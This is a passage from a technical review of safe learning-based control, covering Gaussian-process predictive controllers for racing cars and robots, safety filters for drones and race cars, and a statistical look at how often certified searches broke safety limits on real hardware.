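| Controller | Lap time | Average squared breach of the track limit (×10⁻³) |
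|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 9.55 s | 65.1, after removing 8 laps |
| Learned correction, 10 summary points | 8.90 s | 1.2 |
| Learned correction, all data | 8.80 s | 0.7 |
| True model known exactly | 8.76 s | 2.9 |

With the learned correction, laps were 7% faster than with the nominal model, and breaches were small but not zero. The real gap is wider than it appears in the table because the first row excludes eight laps in which the car lost the track completely.

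The last row helps separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of caution. The controller that knew the true model was the fastest, but it broke the limit more than the learning controllers did because it cut corners. The difference comes partly from the learned margins and partly from the simulation's time steps, which introduce a small error that the Gaussian process learned and the "true" model left out. The table doesn't show how much each contributes.

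Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger then raced remote-controlled cars, sending a new command every 20 ms. By their account, this was the first use of Gaussian-process predictive control on a physical system this complex at that control rate. They report that it improved both performance and safety over the nominal controller. The cautious margins relied on the approximations described above, so the experiment is evidence of how the method usually behaves but does not establish a guaranteed level of risk.

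The same study includes a simulated underwater vehicle that started with no useful data. The vehicle had to change its pitch angle on command without falling more than 10 degrees below the target. Its Gaussian process began with 30 artificial points at zero, and every half second it added a new measurement and discarded the oldest point. At first the plan kept a visible distance from the limit, because the model had no data at the speeds the manoeuvre required. A linear predictive controller with the same cost function broke the limit on both changes of target. The margin here was two standard deviations for each limit, which accepts a 2.3% risk of breaking it.

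In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing*, Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to a full-size car from AMZ Driverless, a student racing team in Zurich. The controller learned while driving and kept the most informative measurements in a store of 300 points, so the computation did not grow with the distance driven. Lap times fell by 10%, and they report that the car stayed safe. The controller used safety margins but had no certificate, and tests of a single car on a test track give little basis for estimating how often it would breach its constraints.

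### Off-road robots

Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot had already tested a related controller on an off-road robot. In *Robust Constrained Learning-based NMPC enabling reliable mobile robot path tracking* (2016), the 900 kg robot, which steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds, located itself with cameras and followed paths at up to 2 m/s. The controller's limits represented solid obstacles or the distance from the path beyond which the robot could no longer locate itself. The experiments covered more than 5 km.

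This controller replaces the slope-based calculation with a sigma-point transform, which passes a few representative states around the predicted one through the nonlinear model and fits a new Gaussian to the results. This usually follows a curved model better than a single slope does, but it is still an approximation. "Robust" in the title therefore means that the controller plans against the model's confidence bounds, not that the robot is proven to stay in its corridor.

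The robot drove slowly and conservatively on the first runs, when the model was uncertain, and sped up as data from earlier runs reduced the uncertainty. Repeating a path suits this method because the robot collects data where it will later need them, as a race car does on a fixed circuit. Neither experiment tests how well the margins hold on unfamiliar ground.

*A Learning-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for a Real Go-Kart* (2023) models the vehicle's dynamics as a black box with Gaussian processes. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) uses predictive control to check whether another controller's commands would keep the car within the track borders.

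### A certificate for the lap time

A predictive controller also has settings that someone must tune, such as the weights that balance progress along the track against straying from the reference line. These weights strongly affect the lap time, and poor ones can make a car crawl or stop. Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025), in *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, tuned two of them on a 1:28 scale car with an algorithm called COAT-MPC. The Gaussian process predicts the lap time from the weights, while the car's model stays fixed. The certificate covers whole laps, as it does in SafeOpt.

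The limit is a maximum lap time, equal to the time of one lap with the starting weights, multiplied by a factor of at least 1. COAT-MPC builds its certified set much as the original SafeOpt did. Like GoOSE on the industrial drives, it picks the most promising pair of weights and enlarges the set only towards that pair. It stops when the pair is certified and its performance is known to within a chosen tolerance. Stopping early also avoids the risk of further laps. COAT-MPC has the same two proven guarantees as SafeOpt, but its bound on the number of laps, unlike the older bounds, doesn't grow directly with the number of candidate settings.

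Each weight could range from 0 to 1,000, and the search covered 10,000 combinations of the two. It began with both weights at 500, a setting known from manual tuning. The length scale was a tenth of the range. The group ran each method three times on the real car.

| Method | Laps per run | Violations per run | Violations per lap | Best lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAT-MPC | 21.7 | 0.33 | 1.5% | 6.49 s |
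| SafeOpt | 70 | 5.33 | 7.6% | 6.52 s |
| GP-UCB (no limit) | 70 | 7.0 | 10% | 6.82 s |
| Weighted maximum likelihood (no limit) | 70 | 6.66 | 9.5% | 6.95 s |

COAT-MPC had one violation in total. If its true violation rate were the same as SafeOpt's, it would have one violation or fewer about 4% of the time, assuming independent laps. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but the evidence comes from three runs. The two safe methods found equally fast laps, and COAT-MPC needed less than a third as many laps to do so.

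SafeOpt's result is more surprising, because it broke the limit in about 16 of 210 laps, not far below the methods that ignored the limit. In simulation, it averaged 1.8 violations in 70 laps and COAT-MPC had none in 28. Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues say that errors in the car's estimate of its own position affected the hardware runs and could have caused crashes, and they suggest that something similar explains COAT-MPC's single violation. Such a crash doesn't fit the Gaussian process's assumption of modest random noise in the lap time, because it produces a sudden, very bad result at weights that may be good. The acceptable region was also much smaller on the real car than in simulation, which left less room for error in the search.

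The experiments don't quite match the theorem either, because the group fixed the confidence multiplier at about 2.2 (β = 5.0) by rule of thumb, as most practical applications do.

The theorem also states that the car always respects its physical limits, such as the track borders. That part relies on the predictive controller, and the proof assumes that the controller's model describes the car exactly. The earlier experiments added learned corrections because such models are inexact. COAT-MPC is therefore certified to avoid slow laps, but the real car relied only on an ordinary predictive controller to stay within the track borders.

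### Stronger proofs, still in simulation

Racing research still uses Gaussian-process corrections. *MAP2* (2026), for example, combines one with predictive control and a pursuit controller. Some recent work aims for firmer safety margins but has been tested only in simulation. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) derives its margin from how quickly neighbouring trajectories of the controlled car converge. The margin grows along the 2.4-second plan, which leaves the car more freedom at the start than a fixed margin would. The test, on a simulated Yas Marina Circuit, used an assumed level of uncertainty instead of one learned from data. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) does learn a correction but leaves experimental validation to future work.

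*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete proof. Its method, SageDynX, keeps every model of the vehicle that is consistent with the data so far. It accepts a plan only if, under all of these models, the vehicle respects every limit and ends in a known safe set. This avoids two of the shortcuts above, the Gaussian approximation of future states and the use of plans without a guaranteed safe ending. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vehicle stays within its limits at all times, without being reset between trials.

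To learn, SageDynX searches for an accepted plan that would, under at least one of the models, reach a state about which it has little data. The vehicle either reaches that state and measures it, or ends up elsewhere, which shows that the model was wrong along the way. Exploration therefore doesn't require steering the vehicle exactly to the target state.

The guarantee that it learns enough weakens quickly as plans get longer. To be sure of a measurement with uncertainty of at least ε, the planner has to find a predicted uncertainty of

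ε + L_w · S · (ε + η), with S = 1 + (L + L_w) + (L + L_w)² + … up to the length of the plan,

where L limits how fast the vehicle's motion magnifies a difference between two states, L_w limits how fast the uncertainty changes, and η is the largest possible disturbance. With L at 1.05 and L_w at 0.05, a 30-step plan requires about 9.2·ε + 8.2·η. A 60-step plan requires more than 150 times ε, plus a similar multiple of η. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this condition, but the promise of near-optimal driving does.

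Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated car with four state variables and a simulated drone with six. Over ten random seeds for each, its accumulated tracking error relative to a controller that knew the true dynamics was about a tenth that of two simpler methods, one that did not learn and one that explored before pursuing the task.

A hardware version would face practical obstacles. The car's controller took 32 ms on average to compute one plan on a laptop with a graphics processor, while the miniature cars of 2017 received a new command every 20 ms. The software also checks only a finite sample of models, whereas the theorem covers all of them, and the group relies on an earlier result for how a sample can represent the rest. Above all, an engineer must supply the norm bound, the Lipschitz constants, a hard limit on the disturbances and an initial safe set that is valid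 for every model consistent with the first data. For a race car, that set could be a slow circuit around the middle of the track, if someone can show that the car will stay on it however its tyres behave.

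## Can a robot's actions be checked one by one while it learns?

The racing controllers handled driving and safety in a single plan. A safety filter separates the two. A learner proposes each action, and the filter replaces any that could lead to a state with no guaranteed recovery. In flight tests, such a filter kept a quadrotor from hitting the floor while it learned to fly from an untrained controller. When a fan created a disturbance that the filter's model didn't cover, safety depended on an extra check of the model.

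Two 2026 studies trained a small race car on real hardware and reported average collision penalties within a set limit. Their proofs do not cover the neural networks that ran on the car.

### Three ways to find the point of no return

A drone one metre above the floor has broken no limit, but if it is falling fast enough, it cannot avoid a crash. A filter therefore has to determine which states the machine can recover from. There are three common ways to do this.

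Worst-case reachability treats the problem as a game. The controller tries to keep the machine away from its limits, while an imaginary opponent picks the most harmful disturbance within a stated bound. A computer solves this game in advance on a grid of states and gives each state a safety value V, the minimum distance from the limits that the controller can still guarantee. The learner may take any action while V is above zero, and at V = 0 the filter applies the best evasive action from a stored table.

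Suppose a drone's model predicts that full thrust accelerates it upwards at 6 m/s², with an error of at most 1.5 m/s². In the worst case the drone brakes at 4.5 m/s², so it needs v²/9 metres to stop when falling at speed v. If the learner cuts the motors at a height of 1.5 m, the drone reaches the edge of the recoverable region at 1.03 m, falling at 3.0 m/s, and the filter must apply full thrust. If the model actually overestimates this acceleration by 2.5 m/s², the drone brakes at only 3.5 m/s² and hits the floor at 1.4 m/s, even though the filter followed its table exactly.

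The grid is the main obstacle. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 states and six need a trillion.

A barrier function h replaces the table with a formula that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At every step, the filter looks for the command closest to the learner's that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h,

where α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. For the drone, h can be its height minus its braking distance. At a height of 0.94 m and a falling speed of 2 m/s, h is 0.5 m. With α at 2 per second, the drone must already brake at 2.25 m/s², half its guaranteed maximum. The reachability filter would still let it fall freely, so the barrier function intervenes earlier but more gently.

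Finding a valid h is difficult for a complicated robot. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* that it takes detailed knowledge of both the robot and its surroundings. Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2018) proposed barrier certificates for a quadrotor and used a Gaussian process to learn its dynamics.

A predictive safety filter checks each action as the robot runs, without computing a region in advance. It simulates the learner's next action and searches for a short backup plan that starts from the resulting state, respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If it finds a plan, it stores the plan and lets the robot take the action. Otherwise, the robot carries out the next step of the last stored plan. If the model is right, a safe option therefore always exists, but the search has to finish within one control step. Tearle and colleagues used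 a filter of this type for racing with a miniature car.

### Learning to fly from free fall

In 2012, Aswani and others flew a quadrotor using learning-based predictive control, which uses a learned model to improve performance and a fixed model with error bounds to enforce the limits. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues object that a safety model fixed in advance restricts exploration at best, and at worst fails to keep the real machine safe. Their reachability filter updates its error bounds from flight data, an idea the group had begun to develop in earlier papers, including one by Akametalu and others in 2014.

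They tested the filter on vertical flight only, while an on-board controller kept the drone steady sideways. The safety model therefore had just two variables, height and vertical speed:

vertical acceleration = k·u + c + d,

where u is the thrust command between 0 and 1 and d is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state. To find the constants k and c, the group placed the drone on a scale and measured how much lighter it became as thrust increased. The limits were the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. The learner adjusted the gains of a feedback controller by policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which changes the gains in whatever direction improves recent results.

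In the first flight, the learner's gains all started at zero, so the drone dropped as soon as the learner took control in mid-air. The filter, which assumed a disturbance of at most 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust at the edge of the recoverable region and brought the drone to a hover just above the floor. For the next several seconds, control switched rapidly between the learner and the filter near that edge.

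At about 40 seconds, the learner climbed towards its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, and the filter intervened only during the steep descents. The drone never crashed, although its initial controller could not fly it.

The interventions also slowed the learning, because this type of learner improves by observing the effects of its own commands and the filter kept replacing them. A filter can make a very poor starting controller safe, but the learner makes little progress until it can stay away from the edge of the safe region by itself.

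### When the real disturbance differs from the model

The table of safety values is only as good as its disturbance bound. Fisac and colleagues learn the bound with a Gaussian process, using the 95% confidence interval of the disturbance at each state, and then recompute the table. Between updates, they monitor whether new measurements still fit. The learner keeps control only if

V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀,

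where λ(x) is the current probability that the disturbance at state x lies within the bound, and λ₀ is a threshold that the engineer picks.

Suppose that when the table was computed, the disturbance had a 95% probability of being within a bound of ±1.5 m/s². New measurements then shift the estimated disturbance to 1.0 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and that probability falls to 84%. With a threshold of 90%, the filter would take over, even if the table still lists the state as safe.

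The second flight began with hand-tuned gains and the same cautious bound. After 10 seconds, the software fitted a first disturbance model and took about two seconds to compute a new safe region from it. This region was too large because the model was overconfident after so little data. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, and the filter repeatedly kept it from descending.

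After 20 seconds of data, the software computed a smaller region, still larger than the original one, and the drone resumed its task without further interventions of this kind. The whole flight path, including the part flown while the software was using the faulty region, lay inside the final region.

Fisac and colleagues re-estimate their kernel settings for every new model and rely on the running check to catch mistakes in flight, whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their settings before the first flight.

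In the third test, a lighter drone followed a slow up-and-down path with an assumed disturbance of up to 2 m/s². At about 45 seconds, the group switched on a fan that blew at the drone from the side and slightly upwards. The wind was strongest near the floor. As the on-board controller countered the sideways push, it disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include.

With the running check, the drone detected the mismatch and retreated from the windy region. Fisac and colleagues show that without the check, the same situation can end in a collision with the ground, as in the worked example where the true error exceeded the assumed one. This test is often used to describe *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* methods. A caption in the 2017 survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* attributes the difference to learning, but Fisac and colleagues say they switched off the check on the guarantee.

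The check can react to a disturbance only after detecting it. The fan suited this method because the wind grew gradually as the drone descended, and the drone could escape it by climbing. If a sudden gust hit at the edge of the recoverable region, the drone would have no time to retreat.

The flights also used a weaker check than the one behind the main guarantee. The main guarantee needs the bound to hold only at every state on one closed boundary between the drone and the edge of the region, because the evasive action can stop the drone there. Calculating the probability that it holds means evaluating many states jointly, and the available software could handle only about 25 at a time, so the group checked only the drone's current state. This guarantees, with probability λ(x), that the evasive action will not reduce the safety value at that moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that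 it does not ensure safety over a whole flight.

### A race car with a cautious backup driver

A table over height and speed is feasible, but a race car has seven state variables, and delays in its steering and sensors add more. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which replaces the table with a prior policy, a cautious driving rule that is trained in a simulator or on recorded data and already respects the safety limit. The filter estimates how much more harm the car would do if it took the learner's action now and then followed the prior policy to the end of the episode.

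Each step has a cost, such as the energy of a collision, and an episode has a total budget d. The learner's action runs if

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(state, action) < d,

where Q is a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost and γ is a discount factor just below 1, so that a cost t steps into the episode counts slightly less. Otherwise the prior policy acts. With a budget of 15 and a cost of 4 so far, an action with a discounted estimate of 8 may run, and one with an estimate of 12 may not.

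The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the car is uncertain. The theorem sets the weight of this penalty at

C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/s,

where C is the highest possible cost of one step (or the kernel's maximum, if that is larger), n is the number of state variables, β is the confidence multiplier and s is the noise level. With n = 7, γ = 0.99, β = 2 and s = 0.1, the weight is about 7,200·C. A single step with a model uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 72·C to the estimate, although the worst possible episode costs only 100·C in total. A filter with this weight would almost always choose the prior policy. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues varied the weight as a setting. Larger values kept the cost within the budget more reliably, and smaller ones gave better performance.

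SOOPER also addresses the problem that slowed the learning quadrotor. The learner practises mostly inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the filter would intervene. It then receives only the reward that the prior policy is expected to earn from that point, so it learns to avoid interventions whenever a better route exists.

In simulation, the filter intervened less as training went on. A version without these early endings kept incurring high costs on a simulated race car. In another simulated task, a hand-written backup that only braked also kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with a prior policy that could do part of the task.

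The hardware test used a remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five training runs, the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The group repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes by its estimate, and again reports improvement within the budget.

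Touching a tyre incurs a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a gentle touch uses little of the budget. The plots show the mean and standard error over five repetitions, and an average of 12 could come from four runs at 5 and one at 40. The theorem limits only the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode over the budget would not contradict it. For the real car, the plots show reward and cost but not how often the filter intervened.

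The proof assumes normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known RKHS norm bound and a prior policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. The car instead used a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. Wendl and colleagues say these uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice, but this is an empirical finding about their tasks and the proof does not cover it.

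### Testing a policy on several models before driving

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the same race-car setup but checked safety between episodes. Their method, SBSRL, draws several models of the car that fit the data and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the budget in all of them. During an episode, the policy drives without a filter or a backup.

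This spares the car sudden handovers, but it can't correct a bad decision during the drive. It also replaces an impossible calculation, the worst case over all plausible models, with a finite number of tests. The theorem requires enough samples for at least one of them to be close to the real car:

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ))),

where δ is the accepted chance of failure, B is the norm bound and φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. For seven state variables, B = 1.5 and δ = 1%, the formula demands at least 12,000 samples even if φ is ignored. With B = 3 it demands more than 200 trillion. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their Gaussian-process simulations and five neural networks on the car.

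The software also gave the networks a short history of measurements and commands to compensate for delays, which raised the number of inputs to 45. A Gaussian process would work poorly with that many inputs and that much data. Vignola and colleagues state that the neural version "does not inherit the GP [Gaussian process] theorems".

Before the first episode of online learning, the car collected 25,000 real transitions under a safe but mediocre policy to train and calibrate the models. Each transition recorded one state, the action taken and the next state. The car then drove 75 learning episodes in each of three repetitions. The budget was 15 units of kinetic energy lost in collisions, set to allow light contact with the tyres.

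SBSRL improved on the starting policy and kept the average cost within the budget. A version that used the networks' average prediction and ignored their disagreement had higher costs during training. Both versions started from the same data and the same trained networks, so this comparison isolates the benefit of accounting for disagreement better than a comparison with the starting policy would. However, it is based on only three repetitions, and the plots again show averages, so a reader cannot count the episodes that went over the budget.

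### When a robot does not land where it aims

All these methods require some knowledge of how the machine moves, but a robot may also face surroundings with unknown dangers. A rover on sand, for example, may slide into a neighbouring spot by accident. The Safe Stochastic Explorer by Shinde and colleagues handles such cases by checking every place the robot might end up. It uses a Gaussian process to learn how dangerous each place is, and assumes that the probabilities of slipping are known.

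In its complete form, the method works on a grid and admits a new cell only under three conditions.

1. The pessimistic prediction of danger at the cell is below the threshold.
2. From that cell, the robot can return to the region already known to be safe, whatever slips occur on the way.
3. Every cell in which the robot might land while trying to reach it also meets the first two conditions.

For continuous movement, the group drops the return condition because it is too hard to compute. The robot can still avoid danger at each step but may get stuck. A third version handles contact with objects. It learns a separate model for each object, in coordinates relative to that object, so earlier data remain useful after the object moves.

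The ground-robot tests were all in simulation. On the grid, the robot moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. The comparison method, GoOSE, was adapted to check the robot's intended next state but still did not account for slipping.

| Simulated test | Runs per method | Runs that broke the limit, GoOSE | Runs that broke the limit, Explorer | Goal reached, GoOSE | Goal reached, Explorer |
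|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | 80 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 100% |
| Ground robot, continuous movement | 425 | 50% | 7% | 42% | 70% |
| Arm pushing objects | 55 | 51% | 0–4% | 36% | 76–82% |

The ranges in the last row come from assuming two different amounts of scatter in the movement. With the larger amount, there were no violations, but the robot reached the goal less often. Shinde and colleagues attribute the violations in continuous movement mainly to poorly chosen kernel settings.

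They also tried lowering the confidence multiplier by 1% whenever the robot found nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45. This raised the success rate in continuous movement from 70% to 88%, but violations rose from 7% to 10%. At the minimum, the multiplier gives only about 93% confidence at a single state. The arm tests also lowered the multiplier this way.

In the hardware test, a Franka Panda arm with a spatula had to cross a table by pushing past crisp cans. The cans looked alike, but the group had filled them with different amounts of rock and foam so that they tipped differently. A camera measured how far each can leaned. In the simulated version, leaning more than about 18 degrees counted as unsafe.

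A can's lean angle stays at zero until the arm touches the can, so the angle gives the Gaussian process no early warning. Shinde and colleagues therefore added a cost for being close to a can. In simulation, this cost was 2.5 at a distance of 20 cm and 5 at contact, so it rose before contact, much as a legged robot's tilt rises before a fall.

The arm reached its goal in both layouts the group presents, one with widely spaced cans and one with closely spaced cans, and no can leaned past the limit. The comparison method on the real table drove straight to the goal and knocked cans over. It is a much weaker baseline than the adapted GoOSE used in simulation. Shinde and colleagues do not report the number of hardware trials or the violation rate. The arm also ran the object version of the method, which lacks the guaranteed return and does not model cans knocking into each other.

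## How often were safety limits broken despite the guarantees?

About half of the hardware studies that ran a certified search and described its trials report at least one broken limit. Most of these violations did no harm. The worst outcomes were a stopped proton beam and four crashes of small drones that the experimenters had altered partway through. Most of the studies without violations were too short to show that the true rate is low.

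### How many experiments there are

Stenger and colleagues counted 110 papers, published by the end of 2025, that used Bayesian optimization to tune a controller and ran every trial on a physical machine. They searched titles and abstracts for "Bayesian optimization" in ten leading control venues, ten leading robotics venues and two large control conferences, and added papers from elsewhere. They don't claim the list is complete. Of the 110 papers, 57 use the plain method, with no limits or other extensions, and 16 use safe exploration.

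The 16 papers include fewer than 16 separate tests of a certificate. Two of them, by Berkenkamp and colleagues, share the same 30 drone flights, and two others, on the walking robot Cassie and the hockey robot, lack SafeOpt's theorem. The list classifies the four-gain drone study by Duivenvoorden and colleagues under ordinary constraints and omits the proton accelerator study, although both had violations. The search also missed work that does not use the term "Bayesian optimization", such as the fuel-system study and the safety filters.

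### A race car that crossed its own limit

One of the 16 papers describes a full-size race car, and its safety-limit violations appear only in a figure caption. Wischnewski wrote the 2019 paper with Johannes Betz and Boris Lohmann and reprinted it in *Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (2023). They tested the DevBot 2.0, an electric prototype from the driverless racing series Roborace, with a safety driver at the Monteblanco circuit in Spain.

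The algorithm, a version of SafeOpt, tuned a single factor, the fraction of the planner's assumed tyre grip that the car may use. With a factor of 0.8, the car may accelerate, brake and corner at up to 80% of the assumed limit. Changing the factor changed the car's speed but not its racing line. A higher factor means a faster lap, so the algorithm searched for the highest safe one.

After each lap, the software computed three safety values:

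- the largest wheel slip, with a limit of 10%;
- the largest difference between the slip angles of the front and rear axles, which grows when the front tyres run out of grip, with a limit of 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees);
- the largest sideways distance from the planned line, with a limit of 0.7 m.

The search ran for 14 laps and settled on a factor of 0.83. Wheel slip exceeded the 10% limit on some laps, though the text does not say how many. The safety driver noticed no instability and the measurements showed none, so the group concluded that the limit was probably too strict. Despite breaking the limit, the search ended up more cautious than the engineers, who had reached a factor of 0.9 by hand. Cornering speed grows with the square root of the allowed acceleration, so the certified result would be about 4% slower than theirs in corners where grip is the limit.

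The group blames the prior. SafeOpt normally treats untried settings as unsafe until nearby data prove otherwise. Here the engineers instead gave the model an expected value for each safety quantity:

expected value = limit · exp(5.5 · (factor − 1)).

This formula reaches the limit at a factor of 1.0 and three times the limit at 1.2. At 0.83 it predicts a wheel slip of 3.9%, and the model's prior standard deviation was 1 percentage point. Even after adding three standard deviations, the pessimistic prediction is only 6.9%. By the same arithmetic, all three limits already permitted every factor up to about 0.90 before the car had driven a lap. (The paper's plots show bands of three standard deviations, but Stenger and colleagues list the study under a multiplier of 2, which would permit factors up to 0.94.)

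The certificate thus depended mainly on the engineers' belief that factors below 1.0 are harmless. Wheel slip was high even at a factor of 0.5, which the group attributes to the car starting from a standstill. The search continued anyway because the prior already marked other factors as safe.

Later papers describe the cause differently. Stenger and colleagues attribute the violations to wrongly chosen hyperparameters of the Gaussian process, which many readers will take to mean the kernel's length scale. But the usual remedy, a shorter length scale, would have made this search less cautious. Suppose the car measures 9% slip at a factor of 0.80, where the formula predicts 3.3%. With the group's length scale of 0.04, the pessimistic prediction for a factor of 0.84 rises to 9.4%, which just passes. With a length scale of 0.02, the prediction is only 7.9%, because the bad reading has less influence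 on its neighbours and the model returns sooner to the incorrect formula.

Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann claim "reliable and safe operation" in their abstract only for the simulations, and say that the algorithm worked on the real car. The dissertation's summary is less careful, describing the method as exploring cautiously "without violating the safety metrics", although the reprinted caption mentions unsafe samples.

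Wischnewski also points out that the algorithm learns only after a full lap, a weakness that the violations did not expose. If it picks too high a factor and the car barely gets through the first corner, the algorithm will keep that factor for the remaining corners, whereas a human driver would slow down.

### A test car without violations

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, extended LoSBO to handle several safety limits. LoSBO's certificate depends only on a slope limit and a maximum noise level, not on the Gaussian process. They used the method to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a closed track, driving at about 55 km/h on the straights. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path, and its turning rate had to stay below 0.2 rad/s after the software injected an artificial path error of 1 m.

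The group first tuned one controller parameter in 15 trials and then three parameters in 13, with no safety violations. The first search improved the score by 70%, and the second improved it by 28% over its own starting point. The slope limits came from expert knowledge and simulation, so the proof depends on those estimates being correct.

Communication faults also fed some false readings into the search, and the group could correct them only afterwards, from logged data. The guarantee assumes that no reading is off by more than a known amount, so it may not have covered these trials. Menn and colleagues interpret the absence of violations as a sign that the method tolerates such faults, but a false reading that made a setting look safer than it was could have led the method to certify an unsafe one.

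In the simulations, neither this method nor SafeOpt-MC broke a limit in 100 runs of each test, so the comparison provides no evidence that either certificate is safer on this task.

### The record of broken limits

The table covers hardware trials only. Some rows describe an algorithm working outside its assumptions, and the authors usually intended this as a comparison.

| Study | Trials | Violations | Consequence | Cause given |
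|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duivenvoorden and colleagues, drone flying a circle | 187 flights | Some | Inaccurate circles, no crash | Length scale too long |
| Wischnewski, race car | 14 laps | Some | No instability | Prior did not match the car |
| Schillinger and colleagues, fuel system | 50 points | 1 | Point lay close to the border | None |
| Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues, miniature car with SafeOpt | 210 laps | 16 | Laps over the time limit | Errors in the car's position estimate |
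| The same car with COAT-MPC | 65 laps | 1 | Lap over the time limit | Probably the same |
| Kirschner and colleagues, proton accelerator at full current | 110 steps | 1 | Beam stopped | Combined limit not smooth, or noise |
| König and colleagues, rotary drive without context variable | Not given | Some | Mostly larger tracking errors | Algorithm did not know of a changed gain |
| Holzapfel and colleagues, altered drone with two versions of SafeOpt | 20 runs (10 for each version) | 4 | Crashes | Outdated data |
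| Wei and colleagues, spinal stimulation | 504 trials | 3 | Large leg movements, no pain or damage | None |

The causes named in the last column are wrong assumptions: a wrong length scale, a wrong prior, a changed machine, or a signal the model could not represent. The one possible exception is noise on the accelerator, which may be random bad luck, the only failure the theorem allows for. Raising the confidence multiplier would reduce some of these violations, but it would not correct the assumptions.

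### What a clean record can show

If every trial has the same independent chance p of breaking a limit, the probability of no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out a value of p when this probability is below 5%, which happens when p is above roughly 3/n. Thirty trials without a violation therefore rule out only rates above 9.5%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a violation.

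| Study with no violations | Trials | Highest rate per trial that still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Menn and colleagues, test car | 28 | 10.1% |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues, drone | 30 | 9.5% |
| Sukhija and colleagues, robot arm | 150 | 2.0% |
| König and colleagues, positioning stage | 200 | 1.5% |
| Widmer and colleagues, quadruped | about 300 | 1.0% |

These five studies total 708 trials without a violation, which would exclude violation rates above 0.4%. But the total leaves out every study that had a violation, so it is weak evidence about certified searches in general.

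The calculation also assumes independent trials, but trials that an algorithm chooses are not independent, and most of them carry little risk. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* reports that violations occur mainly during expansion, when the algorithm tests the border of the safe set. In the first drone experiment, the early flights stayed close to the seed and the last ones close to the best gains. If ten of the 30 flights tested the border, the absence of violations rules out only violation rates above 26% for those flights. In the search by Duivenvoorden and colleagues, the best setting came at flight 43 and the other 144 flights mostly confirmed it, which makes the violation rate look lower without making exploration safer.

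All trials in a run also share one model. If its length scale is too long, every step towards the border is too large, and a second run with the same settings repeats the mistake. It is therefore better to count failed runs than failed trials. Fiedler and colleagues simulated 10,000 SafeOpt runs on 100 randomly generated functions, each with an RKHS norm of 10, using the common multiplier of 2. In this setting, which they call relatively benign, 2,862 runs had at least one violation.

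If real machines failed at that rate, three clean runs would happen 36% of the time, and ruling out that rate would take nine. The arm and quadruped studies had three runs each, the positioning stage had two, and the first drone study had one. Their clean records are compatible with the simulated failure rate, although the hardware functions may well be smoother than the random simulated ones, which vary over 28 length scales.

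A violation makes the algorithm more cautious, because the bad reading lowers its predictions for nearby settings. In the simulated race-car runs, the search returned to a more cautious factor for a few laps after outliers. Violations therefore tend to cluster early, while the model is still learning where the safe region ends. A run of 200 trials can have a much lower violation rate than a run of 20 on the same machine, even though the machine faced the same danger in both.

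### Comparison with the promised probabilities

The theorem by Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every trial in a run stays within the safety limits. Testing this directly would take 59 complete runs with no broken limits to support a δ of 5%, and 299 to support a δ of 1%. Of the studies in the two tables, the altered-drone study by Holzapfel and colleagues has the most complete runs, but its 20 runs were split evenly between two versions of SafeOpt, and the group counted crashes instead of broken limits.

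Most hardware studies set the confidence multiplier by rule of thumb, so they have no valid δ to compare with the observed violations. If the model is right, a single trial exactly at the edge of the certified set still has a nominal risk of 2.3% with a multiplier of 2 and 0.13% with a multiplier of 3. Trials further inside the set should have a lower risk.

The miniature race car experiments had enough laps for a rough check, and their stated multiplier of about 2.2 implies a violation rate of at most 1.3% per lap. COAT-MPC had one violation in 65 laps (1.5%), which fits. SafeOpt had 16 in 210 laps (7.6%). If it used the same multiplier, it should have had about three at most, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. The model's uncertainty did not describe the real car, which is consistent with the group's explanation that errors in the position estimate spoiled some laps.

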